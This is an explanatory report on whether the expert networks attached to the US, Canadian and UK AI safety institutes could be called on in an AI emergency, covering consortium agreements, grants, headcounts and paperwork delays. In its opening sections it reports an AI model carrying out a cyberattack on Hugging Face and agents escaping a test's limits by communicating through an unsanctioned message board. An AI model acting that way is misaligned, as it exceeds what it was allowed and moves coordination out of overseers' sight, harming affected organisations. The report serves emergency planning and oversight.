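# AI safety institute consortia and research grants as a source of experts in an emergency

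## What the networks are and why a government might call on them

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, so that ministers have technical advice independent of the companies selling the systems. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, said the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US centre), which was also formerly an AI Safety Institute. Canada set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute (the Canadian institute) in November 2024. The US centre and the Canadian institute are both abbreviated to CAISI, but in the titles of US sources CAISI means the US centre.

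Each institute is linked to a network of outside researchers, through a consortium in the United States and through research grants in Canada and the United Kingdom. Governments set up these networks to produce research and standards, but the networks also look like lists of experts to call in an emergency. Whether calling them would help depends on how many people are actually on the lists and what they have agreed to do.

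### The work an emergency would create

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Within days a member of Congress cited the "loss of control" at a hearing, FedScoop reported in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), several agents had escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. Suppose the same behaviour appeared outside a test, in a model that hospitals and banks use every day.

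On the first day of an emergency, the government would need to know whether the reports were true. Somebody would have to reproduce the failure, check whether older versions and rival models failed in the same way, and tell ministers whether switching the model off would do more harm than leaving it on. Perhaps a dozen people could do this, but they would need access to the model and its logs within hours, and officials would have to trust them already.

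By the end of the first week, the questions would be how often the failure occurs, in which uses, and whether the developer's repair works. Testing the repair properly takes people who did not write it. Investigators would also be going through records at the affected organisations, where knowing how a hospital's computers fit together may be more useful than knowing how language models work.

Over a month the job would turn into research. Someone would have to find what in the model's training produced the behaviour, build a test to catch it next time, and advise on the conditions for bringing the model back. The institute's own staff would by then be tired and behind on other work, so some outsiders might be most useful doing the institute's ordinary work. A network could be worth having even if it failed badly on the first day, because a professor who cannot start until the third week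 may still be the best person in the country for the research.

### How many people the institutes have

AISI is the largest of the three. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a job advert from June 2026, gives a total of about 200 staff, including policy, operations and national security staff as well as researchers and engineers. DSIT (2026), the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, puts the technical staff at over 100. These people already have a full workload, having tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the department's count.

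No official headcount for the US centre appears to be public. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that AISI has more than three times the US centre's staff and almost six times its funding. AISI has 200 staff, so the US centre would have fewer than about 67, or nearer 30 if the comparison was with AISI's technical staff alone. The centre is small partly because of limited funding. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Pay is also a reason. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the hearing covered by FedScoop that people who can test models would easily earn more in the private sector, and that the centre should be able to recruit them for "tours of duty".

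There seems to be no published figure for Canada. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, describes a "dedicated office" inside that department and an initial C$50 million over five years. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* reports that the national strategy of June 2026 includes C$50 million to expand the institute. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) tied the expansion to transparent evaluations of AI models. More evaluators would help in an emergency, though neither announcement is about emergencies.

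The best-staffed of the three has a hundred or so technical people. They cover everything from biology to cyber-attacks, and only some of them would know the failing model well, which is why a government might want outside help.

### The three networks

The US consortium belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency that also houses the US centre. NIST announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and work began in January 2024. The first membership list (NIST, 2024) includes Amazon, Anthropic and the model-testing group Apollo Research, but also Bank of America and a trade-union technology institute. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and widened its purpose from guidelines and measurement to innovation and adoption. More than 280 organisations had joined before the change. Existing members have to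 sign an amendment to their agreement, and NIST has invited new ones, so the present number could be lower or higher. Six task groups now do the work, much of it drafting standards and documentation templates. The group that sounds most relevant to an emergency, on chemical and biological security, is a restart of an earlier one, and its stated job is to share insights on evaluation.

Canada's network is a research programme that the Canadian institute funds and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, steers. The government announced it in November 2024 with C$27 million. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) gives its purpose as building "a focused research community on AI safety across Canada", working closely with the national AI institutes, the Vector Institute (Toronto), Mila (Montréal) and Amii (Edmonton). By the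 end of 2025 the programme had announced ten smaller Catalyst grants and two longer Solution Networks, one of them on synthetic content in the courts. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada calls this stream "investigator-led". Work that the government directs goes through a separate stream at the National Research Council, which had 13 projects, so an official with an urgent question might well try the council first.

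AISI runs the British network itself, through grant schemes. Ministers announced the first, the Systemic Safety Grants, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It paid for 20 projects on how AI could disrupt systems such as energy grids and financial markets. The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, offering £50,000 to £200,000 a project to academic institutions and non-profits in any country. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page lists closing the gap between AISI and academic researchers among the fund's aims. The largest scheme, the Alignment Project, supports research on making AI systems behave as intended and has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams around the world.

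These sizes can't be compared directly because the US consortium counts organisations (more than 280), the Canadian programme counts experts (more than 55), and the UK schemes count projects or teams (about 60 in the first Alignment Project round). Members of the US consortium range from Amazon to a small non-profit, and a British team might have two people or ten. Adding the figures up would also risk counting some people twice, since Canada signed a C$1 million partnership with AISI in July 2025 to fund alignment research. The most useful number for an emergency planner is probably the count of individuals named in the US consortium's membership agreements, which NIST should have on file. Only organisations can join, but according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* page, each must name in its agreement every individual who takes part, even informally.

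### What each kind of tie obliges

A surge pool is a group of people outside an organisation whom it can add to its staff for a short time when demand jumps. The pool is latent if these people are only contacts, members or grantees who have not agreed to help in an emergency. It is a standing reserve if they have agreed in advance to answer a call on known terms. A call-out is a government's request that named outside experts start work on an emergency immediately. A call-out duty is a written term that obliges a member or grantee to answer a call-out or make staff available. Most experts have employers, so many also need release, which is the employer's consent to set aside their normal work.

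The measure of success is yield, the share of people on a list who are doing useful work by a stated time after the call-out:

yield at time *t* = people doing useful work by time *t* ÷ people on the list

As a hypothetical example, if officials contact 300 people and 15 are doing useful work a week later, the seven-day yield is 5%. The figure needs a time period because the same list might yield 1% after a day and 20% after a month. It also needs a definition of "useful work". Someone who replies positively but then waits two weeks for a login does not count.

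Yield should depend partly on what people owe. The usual ties, from weakest to strongest, are these.

| Tie | What the outsider normally owes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mailing list | Nothing | Experts who tell the US centre they are interested in working with it |
| Membership | Compliance with the body's rules, and any work the agreement names | The US consortium |
| Grant | The funded project, with reports on it | The UK schemes and the Canadian programme |
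| Contract for services | Specified work at a price; new work needs a new order | A testing firm hired to examine one model |
| Retainer | Availability within an agreed time, for a fee paid in advance | A security firm on standby for break-ins |
| Employment | Whatever work the manager assigns, within the job | AISI's own staff |

NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* page belongs purely to the lowest tier. AI experts can use it to put themselves forward for opportunities such as federal jobs and guest researcher posts. A list of these people might still be useful, since everyone on it has volunteered for something.

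This ranking assumes typical terms. A grant that required experts to respond when called would impose a stronger obligation than an ordinary contract. US consortium members do sign a contract, a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), so their tie may be stronger than the word "membership" suggests. The ranking also doesn't show who is bound. Consortium agreements bind organisations, and grants usually go to a university or charity, so the expert officials need may have no personal obligation to help. However, the expert's employer, who would have to release them, is already a party to the agreement.

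### Capacity, or a list of names

The optimistic view is that a network lets a government do the slow work of finding and checking experts before an emergency rather than during one. NIST screens applicants before it invites them to sign. AISI staff work with shortlisted Challenge Fund applicants on their proposals and then meet the winners regularly, so by the time of an emergency they would know who is good and who responds to messages. Researchers around the world also use Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models, and could presumably run an AISI test without much training. Budd (2026), a US senator writing in defence of the US centre, argues that its collaborative research makes outside organisations better able to monitor and understand frontier AI in ordinary times.

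However, having a list of experts does not guarantee that they can help in an emergency. They have other jobs, some of them at the company whose model is failing. Paperwork can also stop people who are willing to help. Under the rules NIST published in July 2026, a consortium member that wants to send someone new has to wait until NIST returns a fully signed amendment naming that person. NIST wrote on the same page that activities would "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that the consortium had been fairly quiet. Screening an organisation also does not clear its staff to read classified information. The June 2026 executive order that Budd was responding to directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. If the government handled an emergency through that process,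 most outside researchers could not take part.

Extra experts also help little while a safety institute is waiting for a company to give it access. After a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had banned the killer from ChatGPT without telling the police. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company within 48 hours and, as he told senators in the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), demanded that the Canadian institute get a close look at its safety protocols. According to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*, Solomon later said that the institute had access to all of the protocols and then, in the same month, that it was still working with OpenAI to get that access.

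In the United States, it is not obvious who would call on these networks. The US centre had no permanent director in August 2026, as Khanna (2026) complained in a letter to the Commerce Department. Earlier that year, the administration put export controls on two Anthropic models. The centre seems to have tested one of them days before the model went offline, but Transformer found that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Experts called in by the centre could also do good work and have little influence.

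No official document appears to claim or rule out an emergency role for any of the three networks. NIST describes measurement and standards work, CIFAR a research community, and AISI funded projects. The closest wording is on Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* page, which gives the institute the aim of making the government well placed to address AI safety risks "as they arise" but does not mention calling on CIFAR's researchers. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) lists among its principal risks that "an absence of tested plans could delay response" to major incidents, but the entry concerns critical facilities and does not mention AI. Any duty to help would therefore have to be in the agreements that members and grantees signed.

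## What the US consortium's membership agreement lets NIST ask for

Most members of the US consortium signed the same contract, a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) that NIST drafted in 2023. It does not require members to help at short notice. The closest provisions are a promise to make reasonable efforts on a shared research plan and a clause on assigning members to working groups. NIST amended the agreement in 2026, but the parts it has made public add no duty to respond.

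### What members have promised to do

Under clause 3.2, members carry out the consortium's research plan on a "reasonable efforts basis". An organisation that promises reasonable efforts has to try as hard as a sensible organisation in its position would, but it doesn't have to succeed. What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances, so an official could argue that members owe more during an emergency. But the duty covers only the research plan, which is about how to measure AI systems. The plan would probably cover building a test that detects a new failure, but probably not searching a hospital's records to find out which patients the failure affected. A university that offered two people once term had ended could also fairly claim that its efforts were reasonable.

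The phrase seems to be stock text for research in which a late result does little harm, rather than wording NIST chose with AI in mind. The same words appear in the agreement for an unrelated NIST group, the *Food Nutrition and Safety (FNS) Measurements and Methods Consortium*.

Clause 3.6, on assigning members to working groups, may be more useful. An official might set up a group on the failing model, assign the most relevant members to it and hold a first meeting the next morning. The members would already have contracts with NIST, which would save some negotiation. But joining a group does not commit a member to a set number of hours, and a busy member could send one person just to listen.

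On its current application page, NIST expects members to contribute expertise in areas from security vulnerabilities to psychometrics, along with models, data or products, infrastructure for projects, and space for workshops. NIST does not list staff on demand. The infrastructure may be valuable because testing a large model thoroughly takes a lot of computing power, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all founding members.

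A member can leave on 30 days' notice under clause 6.2. This probably matters little, because the worst of an emergency could be over in 30 days, and a member that didn't want to help could stay and do very little under clause 3.2. The expiry date may matter more. Agreements on the 2023 template all end on 15 January 2029, five days before the next presidential inauguration. Unless NIST has moved that date or extends the agreements in time, the new government would have no consortium agreement to call on.

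### Who pays and who carries the risk

Clause 3.3 bars NIST from paying members. NIST could not drop this rule in an emergency, because the federal law on CRADAs lets a laboratory contribute staff, services and equipment to a joint project but not give money to its non-federal partners. Officials would need a different kind of contract to pay for help.

Members therefore pay for anything they do. If a member lends three researchers for two weeks, and each costs $200,000 a year including overheads, the total is about $23,000. That is negligible for Microsoft, and a large university could absorb it. A non-profit with ten staff would lose nearly a third of its workforce for those two weeks, and its funders might object. Some of the specialist testers an official would most want are small organisations of this kind.

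Members may also have to pay NIST an annual fee, which clause 3.5 of the 2023 template sets at $1,000. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the May 2026 notice, describes joining as free, so either NIST has dropped the fee or the summary is wrong. The fee is too small to change anyone's mind about joining or to pay for a reserve of experts. At that rate, 290 members would bring in $290,000 a year, enough to employ one researcher and part of a second.

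Clause 7.2 could cause more trouble. It is an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, and in federal research agreements the outside organisation usually makes that promise to the government. Members are unlikely to worry about this when they are working on a documentation template. But in an emergency, a member's tests might wrongly clear a model, and a hospital might turn it back on. The member's lawyers would probably ask who would pay for any resulting harm before they agreed to release staff.

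Some public bodies cannot sign a CRADA. NIST may let them join under a separate agreement, so the terms could differ between members. An official would need to check each member's agreement before relying on these clauses.

### Whether members could test the failing model

Clause 4.6 excludes national security testing of specific models. This is probably the most damaging clause for an emergency planner, because a model that carries out cyberattacks or helps someone make a pathogen is a national security matter almost by definition. Members could still work on general methods, such as helping to design a test for the dangerous behaviour, but someone else would have to run the test on the model.

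It is unclear whether the 2026 amendment kept the exclusion, because the full amended text does not appear to be public. NIST has sent draft amendments to existing members and gives its template only to qualifying applicants. The amended template may still become public, since the original did even though NIST's founding notice, Federal Register (2023), promised it only to qualifying applicants.

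There is some evidence that NIST has relaxed the rule. According to PolicyRisk, the May 2026 notice allows for separate research groups on national security. NIST alone would decide which members could take part, and it would settle the requirements for classified work later. NIST may have removed clause 4.6, or the groups could exist alongside it, because research on how to test models for national security risks is different from testing a particular model.

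NIST's July 2026 FAQs quote only one passage of the amended agreement, and it suggests that little has changed. The passage is the statement members may make about the consortium in public, and it includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". This is presumably meant to stop companies from advertising NIST's approval, and it is not necessarily a ban on evaluations. But most of the models that hospitals and banks use are commercial products, so an official who wanted members to test one through the consortium would have to explain to NIST's lawyers why the test was not an evaluation. Until the full text is available, planners should assume that the consortium cannot test the failing model.

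The government also has arrangements outside the consortium for testing models. In a March 2026 briefing to its outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) described a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the US centre chairs. Its members are federal bodies, including the National Security Agency and the departments of energy, homeland security and war. Under separate memoranda of understanding with frontier labs, the centre has access to models before and after release. The memoranda also waive the companies' terms of service so that the centre's testers can try to break a model's safeguards. A researcher who arrived through the consortium may not be covered by that waiver.

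The same briefing says the centre has other research or data agreements with seven outside organisations: METR, Scale AI, RAND, SecureBio, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Illinois and the think tank CSIS. The first five were founding members of the consortium. The extra agreements cover things like private benchmarks and proprietary data, so consortium membership was apparently not enough even for ordinary work with these organisations. An official who needs help quickly should probably call these seven first.

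### What else changed in 2026

The renamed consortium has a broader purpose, which is probably less helpful in an emergency. Its work now includes promoting the use of American AI, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement. Members are obliged to work on the research plan, so a change of purpose may change what NIST can ask of them. A request to help judge whether hospitals should switch off an American model would fit poorly in a plan meant to spread the use of such models. However, the statement for members still mentions "secure development and use", which an official could cite to support the request.

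The working groups have also changed. In 2024 the consortium worked on generative AI risk management, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and model safety and security. Neither red-teaming nor model security, the areas closest to emergency work, has its own group in 2026.

Four of the six new groups have slower work. One drafts standards for testing AI systems, one writes templates for documenting models and datasets, one is building tools for NIST's programme on the risks and impacts of AI, and one is identifying open questions in the science of evaluation. Their members may be very good at testing, but these tasks would not prepare them to do it quickly.

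BENGAL, the fifth group, is more promising. It is a joint effort with IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It studies how language models leak sensitive information, reason badly and are compromised by attacks. These failures could plausibly contribute to an emergency, although the group's aim is to make the models safe for intelligence analysts to use. The sixth is the restarted chemical and biological security group. PolicyRisk's summary also lists cybersecurity and the monitoring of AI systems after release among the consortium's focus areas, so NIST could presumably create a more relevant group.

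New organisations can apply at any time, but independent experts cannot join. NIST expects to review applications only about twice a year, so a specialist firm that applied the day after a review might wait six months for the next one.

NIST's announcement told existing members that they must sign the amendment, but the formal notice published the same day (NIST, 2026) states only that NIST may ask them to. NIST does not appear to have published how many members have signed, or what happens to a member that never does. NIST could have proposed a call-out clause at the same time, since it was already asking every member to agree to new terms.

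### Adding a researcher who is not in the agreement

Clause 6.1 of the 2023 template agreement requires a signed amendment for staff changes. This would apply if, for example, a model used in hospitals started to fail and a member university offered a researcher who had studied that kind of failure for years but was not named in its agreement. NIST explains how the requirement works in its July 2026 FAQs.

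Someone must first check what the university has signed. NIST's founding list shows that Purdue University joined through its Governance and Responsible AI Lab and Wichita State University through its aviation research institute, so the researcher's department may have had nothing to do with the consortium. If the university has not yet signed the 2026 amendment, it may have to do so first.

The university then asks NIST to add her. NIST's answers differ on whether this request should go to the consortium manager or the agreements office. NIST checks the change and issues a separate amendment, but only after it completes the current round of amendments. Someone with the authority to bind the university, usually an administrator rather than a professor, signs the amendment. The researcher may take part only after NIST returns the fully signed copy.

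NIST documents each of these steps and the wait for the current round to finish, but it doesn't give a duration for any of them. The times below are therefore estimates based only on the usual pace of contracts offices.

| Step | What NIST requires | Estimate at the normal pace | Estimate if everyone hurries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The university asks for the change | A request that identifies a contact person | 1–2 working days | Same day |
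| NIST checks it and drafts an amendment | Completion of the current round first | 3–10 working days, plus any wait for the round to finish | 1 day, if NIST waives the wait |
| The university signs | A signatory who can bind the university | 2–10 working days | 1 day |
| NIST returns the signed amendment | A fully signed copy that names the researcher | 2–5 working days | Same day |
| Total | | 8–27 working days, plus any wait | About 2 days |

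At the normal pace, the researcher would start between the second and sixth weeks. She would miss the first week's work on how often the failure occurs and whether the repair holds, but she could still help with the longer investigation. If everyone hurried, she could start on about the third day. The difference depends almost entirely on whether a NIST official can put one amendment ahead of the others and whether the university has someone available to sign it. Neither would require a change to the agreement. NIST could test both with a single practice request, which would replace most of the guesses in the table with measurements.

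The wait for the current round is the hardest delay to estimate. By the end of July 2026, NIST had sent drafts to all the original members with active agreements, but it gave no expected completion date. Slow legal review at a few of the many organisations involved could delay everyone's staff changes for months. NIST may well have completed the round by now.

The rule on naming people covers even those who assist with the research but never deal with NIST or another member. If NIST asked a professor named in the agreement to reproduce a failure overnight, she would naturally want to bring in two doctoral students and a colleague who knows the software, but they could not help unless the agreement named them too. The simplest precaution is for a member to name more people than it expects to use, before anything goes wrong.

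### What the consortium has done since 2024

The consortium was most visibly active in its first year. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, members first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. The consortium had more than 290 members by then. NIST dates the meeting to 7 December, but BABL AI, a member that sent a consultant, gives 3 December and describes a hybrid event.

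They presented findings on how organisations could use a voluntary template to report their risk management, work on safeguards against the deliberate misuse of models, and work on the risk that models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. The last of these covered how to assess a model's capabilities, describe the threats and design the evaluations. All of this could be useful background in an emergency, but none of it was done under time pressure, so it does not show how fast members can work together.

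The consortium then largely disappeared from public view. NIST had closed it to new members and expected to reopen applications in 2025, but did not do so until May 2026. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST convene the consortium to develop new ways of measuring AI. Eight months later, NIST's briefing still listed a "re-envisioned" consortium as upcoming.

FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the May announcement as the first news of the consortium in some time and reported that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That criticism is a little harsh for 2024, given the account of the plenary, but seems fair for 2025.

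NIST's descriptions of this period are not quite consistent. In its formal notice of May 2026, NIST described the consortium's research as "ongoing", but by July it expected the research to resume in August. Perhaps a few groups had kept working while most had stopped.

There appears to be no public evidence on whether work resumed in August. NIST updated its application page on 20 October and was still inviting new members. But the page now refers to "super intelligence" throughout, and a September executive order told agencies to use that term instead of "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The update may have changed only the terminology. The lack of other news is weak evidence too, because NIST gives the full list of activities only to members. A planner could find out by asking any member when its group last met.

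The list would be less useful if the groups did not meet between the plenary and August 2026. Members would then have gone about 20 months without working together, and some of the people involved will have changed jobs. If 20% of the named researchers leave their organisations each year, only about 57% of those named in January 2024 would still have been at the same organisation in July 2026.

### The case for calling the consortium anyway

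NIST has already screened these organisations, and each has a principal investigator as its main contact for research. Without the consortium, an official would have to find the right department in nearly 300 organisations and persuade a stranger that the request was genuine.

The contact details are probably more current for principal investigators than for anyone else. NIST told members not to sign an amendment that named an outdated investigator, so the 2026 round of amendments should have corrected those entries. Other staff changes had to wait until the round was over. An official using the list today might therefore reach the right investigator but find that half the listed team has left.

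"Vetted" may also suggest more than NIST has promised. NIST does not publish what its screening covers, and it accepts organisations that submit complete letters of interest on a first come, first served basis. It estimates that the form takes about five minutes, and an applicant that has not yet chosen a team can enter "UNKNOWN". The screening may establish that an organisation is real and has some relevant ability, but it is unlikely to show whether a particular researcher could reproduce a failure in a frontier model overnight.

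The founding list has about 225 entries, of which nearly 40 are universities or parts of universities. Judging by their names and usual work, perhaps 15 of the organisations, or about 7% of the list, specialise in testing advanced models for weaknesses or dangerous behaviour. They include Apollo Research, METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI. The first day's work in an emergency might need only a dozen people, and these 15 organisations might supply them if their staff were free and had access to the model. A contact list for these 15 would be more useful to an official than one for all 290 members.

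Many of the other members could be useful later. The founding members include seven banks, the Cleveland Clinic, Kaiser Permanente and a group financial firms use to share information about cyber threats. If a model failed in hospitals and banks, these members would know how their own systems used it. They would also have their own reasons to help, so the "reasonable efforts" wording would matter much less.

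The members also include AI developers, some of which fund UK grants. OpenAI and Hugging Face, the two companies involved in the cyberattack disclosed in July 2026, were founding members. Having developers as members could help NIST quickly reach the people responsible for a failing model. But an official could not safely share everything with the whole consortium, because a developer's rivals and customers would see it. Foreign organisations can also join, which would make sharing sensitive details even harder.

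The chemical and biological security group is the best candidate for emergency use. Specialists in these risks, such as SecureBio and Gryphon Scientific, were founding members, and the earlier version of the group had produced work by the end of 2024. If a new model seemed to be helping people make a pathogen, members would know what questions to test it with and how to judge the answers. But clause 4.6 excluded that kind of testing, so the group would have to advise on the method while government staff ran the test. This seems workable if someone arranges it beforehand and the advisers do not need to see classified results.

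An official could also phone a principal investigator and ask for a favour outside the agreement. The member would run its own tests at its own expense and send NIST the results. Because this would not be consortium work, neither the rule on naming staff nor clause 4.6 would obviously apply. The researchers would have no access to the government's confidential data, and the developer's terms of service might forbid some of the tests. But if NIST needed to know whether the failure also occurs in the public version, a call on the first morning would probably get an answer before the university's contracts office had started reviewing the amendment.

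## Who can ask the Canadian programme's researchers for help

Nobody in the Canadian government appears to have the power to order CIFAR's researchers to work on an emergency. A federal department funds CIFAR, which funds professors at universities, and each funder can require mainly reports from the recipient. A minister who wanted to give an order would have to turn to the National Research Council, which runs the government-directed research.

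### What the department can ask of CIFAR

CIFAR receives its money under a contribution agreement, a federal contract that pays a recipient for stated purposes and requires reports. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department that leads the Canadian institute, publishes a summary of the agreement, which is worth C$27 million and runs from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029. Its purpose is to research critical questions about AI safety and "inform our understanding of artificial intelligence risks".

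ISED expects the money to produce scientific knowledge, help universities, companies and public bodies collaborate, and help train and retain skilled people. It also expects "knowledge resources" for policymakers, and an official could cite this expectation when asking CIFAR for a briefing on a failing model. The summary includes no emergency role. The full agreement does not appear to be public and could contain a clause on urgent work, but this seems unlikely because CIFAR and ISED both describe the programme as led by researchers.

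The broad purpose may be more useful than any of the expected results. Finding out why a model had started to fail in hospitals would surely count as research on a critical question in AI safety, so CIFAR could probably pay for it without changing the contract. This is an advantage over the US consortium, whose members NIST cannot pay.

CIFAR also seems to have money left. The awards it had announced by March 2026 come to about C$4.1 million, or 15% of the total. Some of the rest will go on running costs and, according to The Logic, on helping the three national AI institutes hire staff scientists to work on safety. But ten researchers working on an emergency for two weeks would cost only about C$77,000, if each costs C$200,000 a year including overheads.

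### What CIFAR can ask of a researcher

CIFAR does not seem to publish its award agreements, but its calls for proposals give the main terms. The most detailed is CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), a call for research led by social scientists and humanities scholars. Winners must send CIFAR a report after the first year and another within 45 days of the end. They must also attend an annual meeting and give a short online presentation to the programme's Research Council, the group of experts that advises CIFAR. The call has no provision for urgent work or for CIFAR to move a researcher onto a different problem.

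Two of the spending rules could get in the way even if the researcher was willing to help. CIFAR pays salaries only for the time people spend on the project. If a postdoctoral researcher spent two weeks on the failing model, CIFAR would have to treat the work as part of the project or somebody else would have to pay. Computing power can also make up no more than 20% of a project's costs, or at most C$14,000 a year, and thorough tests of a large model could use that up quickly. Canadian academics have little computing power to spare elsewhere. Nicolas Papernot, one of the programme's two co-directors, said in early 2025 that the government's C$2 billion for computing was "really just keeping us afloat" (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*).

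The researcher's employer is a separate obstacle. Lead researchers on these projects must hold a faculty post at a Canadian university, so the university would normally decide whether to release them. A professor can usually give up a few evenings without asking anyone, but anything that needs a signature will take longer. Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2026), an internal notice about another CIFAR call, gives some idea of the normal pace. Applicants needed approval from their department, their faculty and the central research office, and the first internal deadline was two weeks before CIFAR's own. A university would presumably move faster in an emergency, but it would probably rely on the same administrators.

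That call was for Solution Networks, CIFAR's larger awards for teams of up to six core members. Members join for their expertise and "not as representatives of an organization", whereas only organisations can join the US consortium. A Canadian official would therefore know which person to phone, but that person's employer would have made no commitment to help. CIFAR also pays no stipend to network members from government or industry, so they would be relying on their employers' goodwill.

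### Which of the researchers an official would want

CIFAR had announced 24 projects in four groups by the end of March 2026. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes the first ten, each of which supported up to two postdocs. *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* (Academica) describes the two Solution Networks. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) covers four awards made through the UK-led Alignment Project, and *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) covers the eight winners of the social science call.

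| Award | Projects | Sum for each | Length | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Grants, June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 | 1 year | Attacks on language models, AI agents, privacy, disinformation, automated laboratories |
| Solution Networks, November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 | 2–3 years | Dialect bias; AI-generated content in the courts |
| Alignment Project awards, February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 a year | 1 year, possibly 2 | Rare failures, corrective training, groups of AI agents, how models learn |
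| Sociotechnical Catalyst Projects, March 2026 | 8 | Up to C$70,000 a year | Up to 2 years | Persuasion, misinformation, certification, Indigenous governance |

Judging by the project descriptions, seven of the 24 are close to the work that would be needed if a frontier model failed. Gauthier Gidel, at Mila in Montréal, is developing a way to find weaknesses in language models automatically, which could help to reproduce a failure on the first day. Two statisticians at the University of Alberta would be very well suited to the first week's work. Bei Jiang works on estimating the rate of failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Linglong Kong is studying whether corrective training can be trusted to remove a behaviour that resists it, which is nearly the same question as whether a developer's repair works.

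Zhijing Jin, at the University of Toronto, studies how to keep control when several AI agents work together. She would be an obvious person to call if agents coordinated without permission. The other three projects look more useful over a month. Yoshua Bengio is working on a guardrail that monitors AI agents, Sheila McIlraith on human-readable rules for agents, and Foutse Khomh and two colleagues on safety checks for models used in robots, software and self-driving cars.

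These seven projects have nine named researchers between them. They clearly know the subject, but the project descriptions do not suggest that any of them has special access to a company's internal models or logs. An official would have to arrange that access separately.

Most of the other 17 projects would help little with a model that had escaped its limits, but some would be useful in other emergencies. Five deal with disinformation or political persuasion. If faked recordings spread during an election, the team behind CIPHER, a tool for detecting foreign interference, would be more useful than any of the model testers. The courts network could advise judges on whether recorded evidence was genuine. The dialect network might notice that a hospital's AI system was failing mainly for patients who speak a particular variety of English, though this is a guess from its title.

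The list also shrinks when grants end. The ten Catalyst Grants of June 2025 lasted a year, so they had probably finished by December 2026 unless CIFAR extended them. They funded four of the seven most relevant projects. The lead researchers on those four may no longer have any obligation to CIFAR, and some of the postdocs will have moved to other jobs. The other three projects have Alignment Project awards, which run until about February 2027 unless CIFAR grants a second year. The longest awards are for work on the courts, dialect bias and social science, so an official who relied only on current grantees would soon have few people who can test models.

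CIFAR could still find the earlier grantees, because each of the ten Catalyst teams included at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research position that CIFAR supports under the national AI strategy. *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026) reports that the government plans to fund about 70 more of these positions. The Chairs have no known call-out duty either, but they are a larger group than the safety programme's researchers.

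A planner should count people rather than projects, because some researchers work on more than one. Jin leads one project and shares another, and Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto is on both a Catalyst team and the courts network. One of the misinformation researchers works at FAR.AI, a founding member of the US consortium, so the Canadian and US governments could both call that person.

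### How fast "rapidly deployed" projects have been

When the programme began, CIFAR promised both longer collaborations and "rapidly deployed projects". So far the rapid projects have taken months to start, rather than the days an official might hope for.

Applications for the first Catalyst Grants closed on 27 February 2025, and CIFAR announced the winners 14 weeks later. The sociotechnical call opened on 3 October 2025 for projects that would start by the end of March 2026, nearly six months later. CIFAR opened the call for Solution Networks on 4 March 2025 and launched the networks on 19 November, more than eight months later. Some winners may have started before the public announcements, so the true delays could be a little shorter.

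This is quite fast for research funding, which is probably all CIFAR meant. CIFAR doesn't seem to have a separate route for urgent proposals. In the sociotechnical call, reviewers scored proposals on originality, impact, excellence, feasibility and mix of disciplines, but not on whether the researchers would be available at short notice.

CIFAR could probably move faster. It expected to fund up to six sociotechnical projects and funded eight, so its plans are somewhat flexible. The Research Council already meets monthly by video and could hold an extra meeting the same day. The main obstacle would be the open competition, which CIFAR would have to skip. One of the first things a planner should ask is whether CIFAR's agreement with ISED allows this.

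### The research a minister can redirect

When the Canadian institute opened, Brooks cited cybersecurity and national security as examples of priorities for the National Research Council's work. The government-directed projects also include testing models jointly with other countries' institutes, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The joint testing is probably the closest anyone in the Canadian system gets to practising for an emergency.

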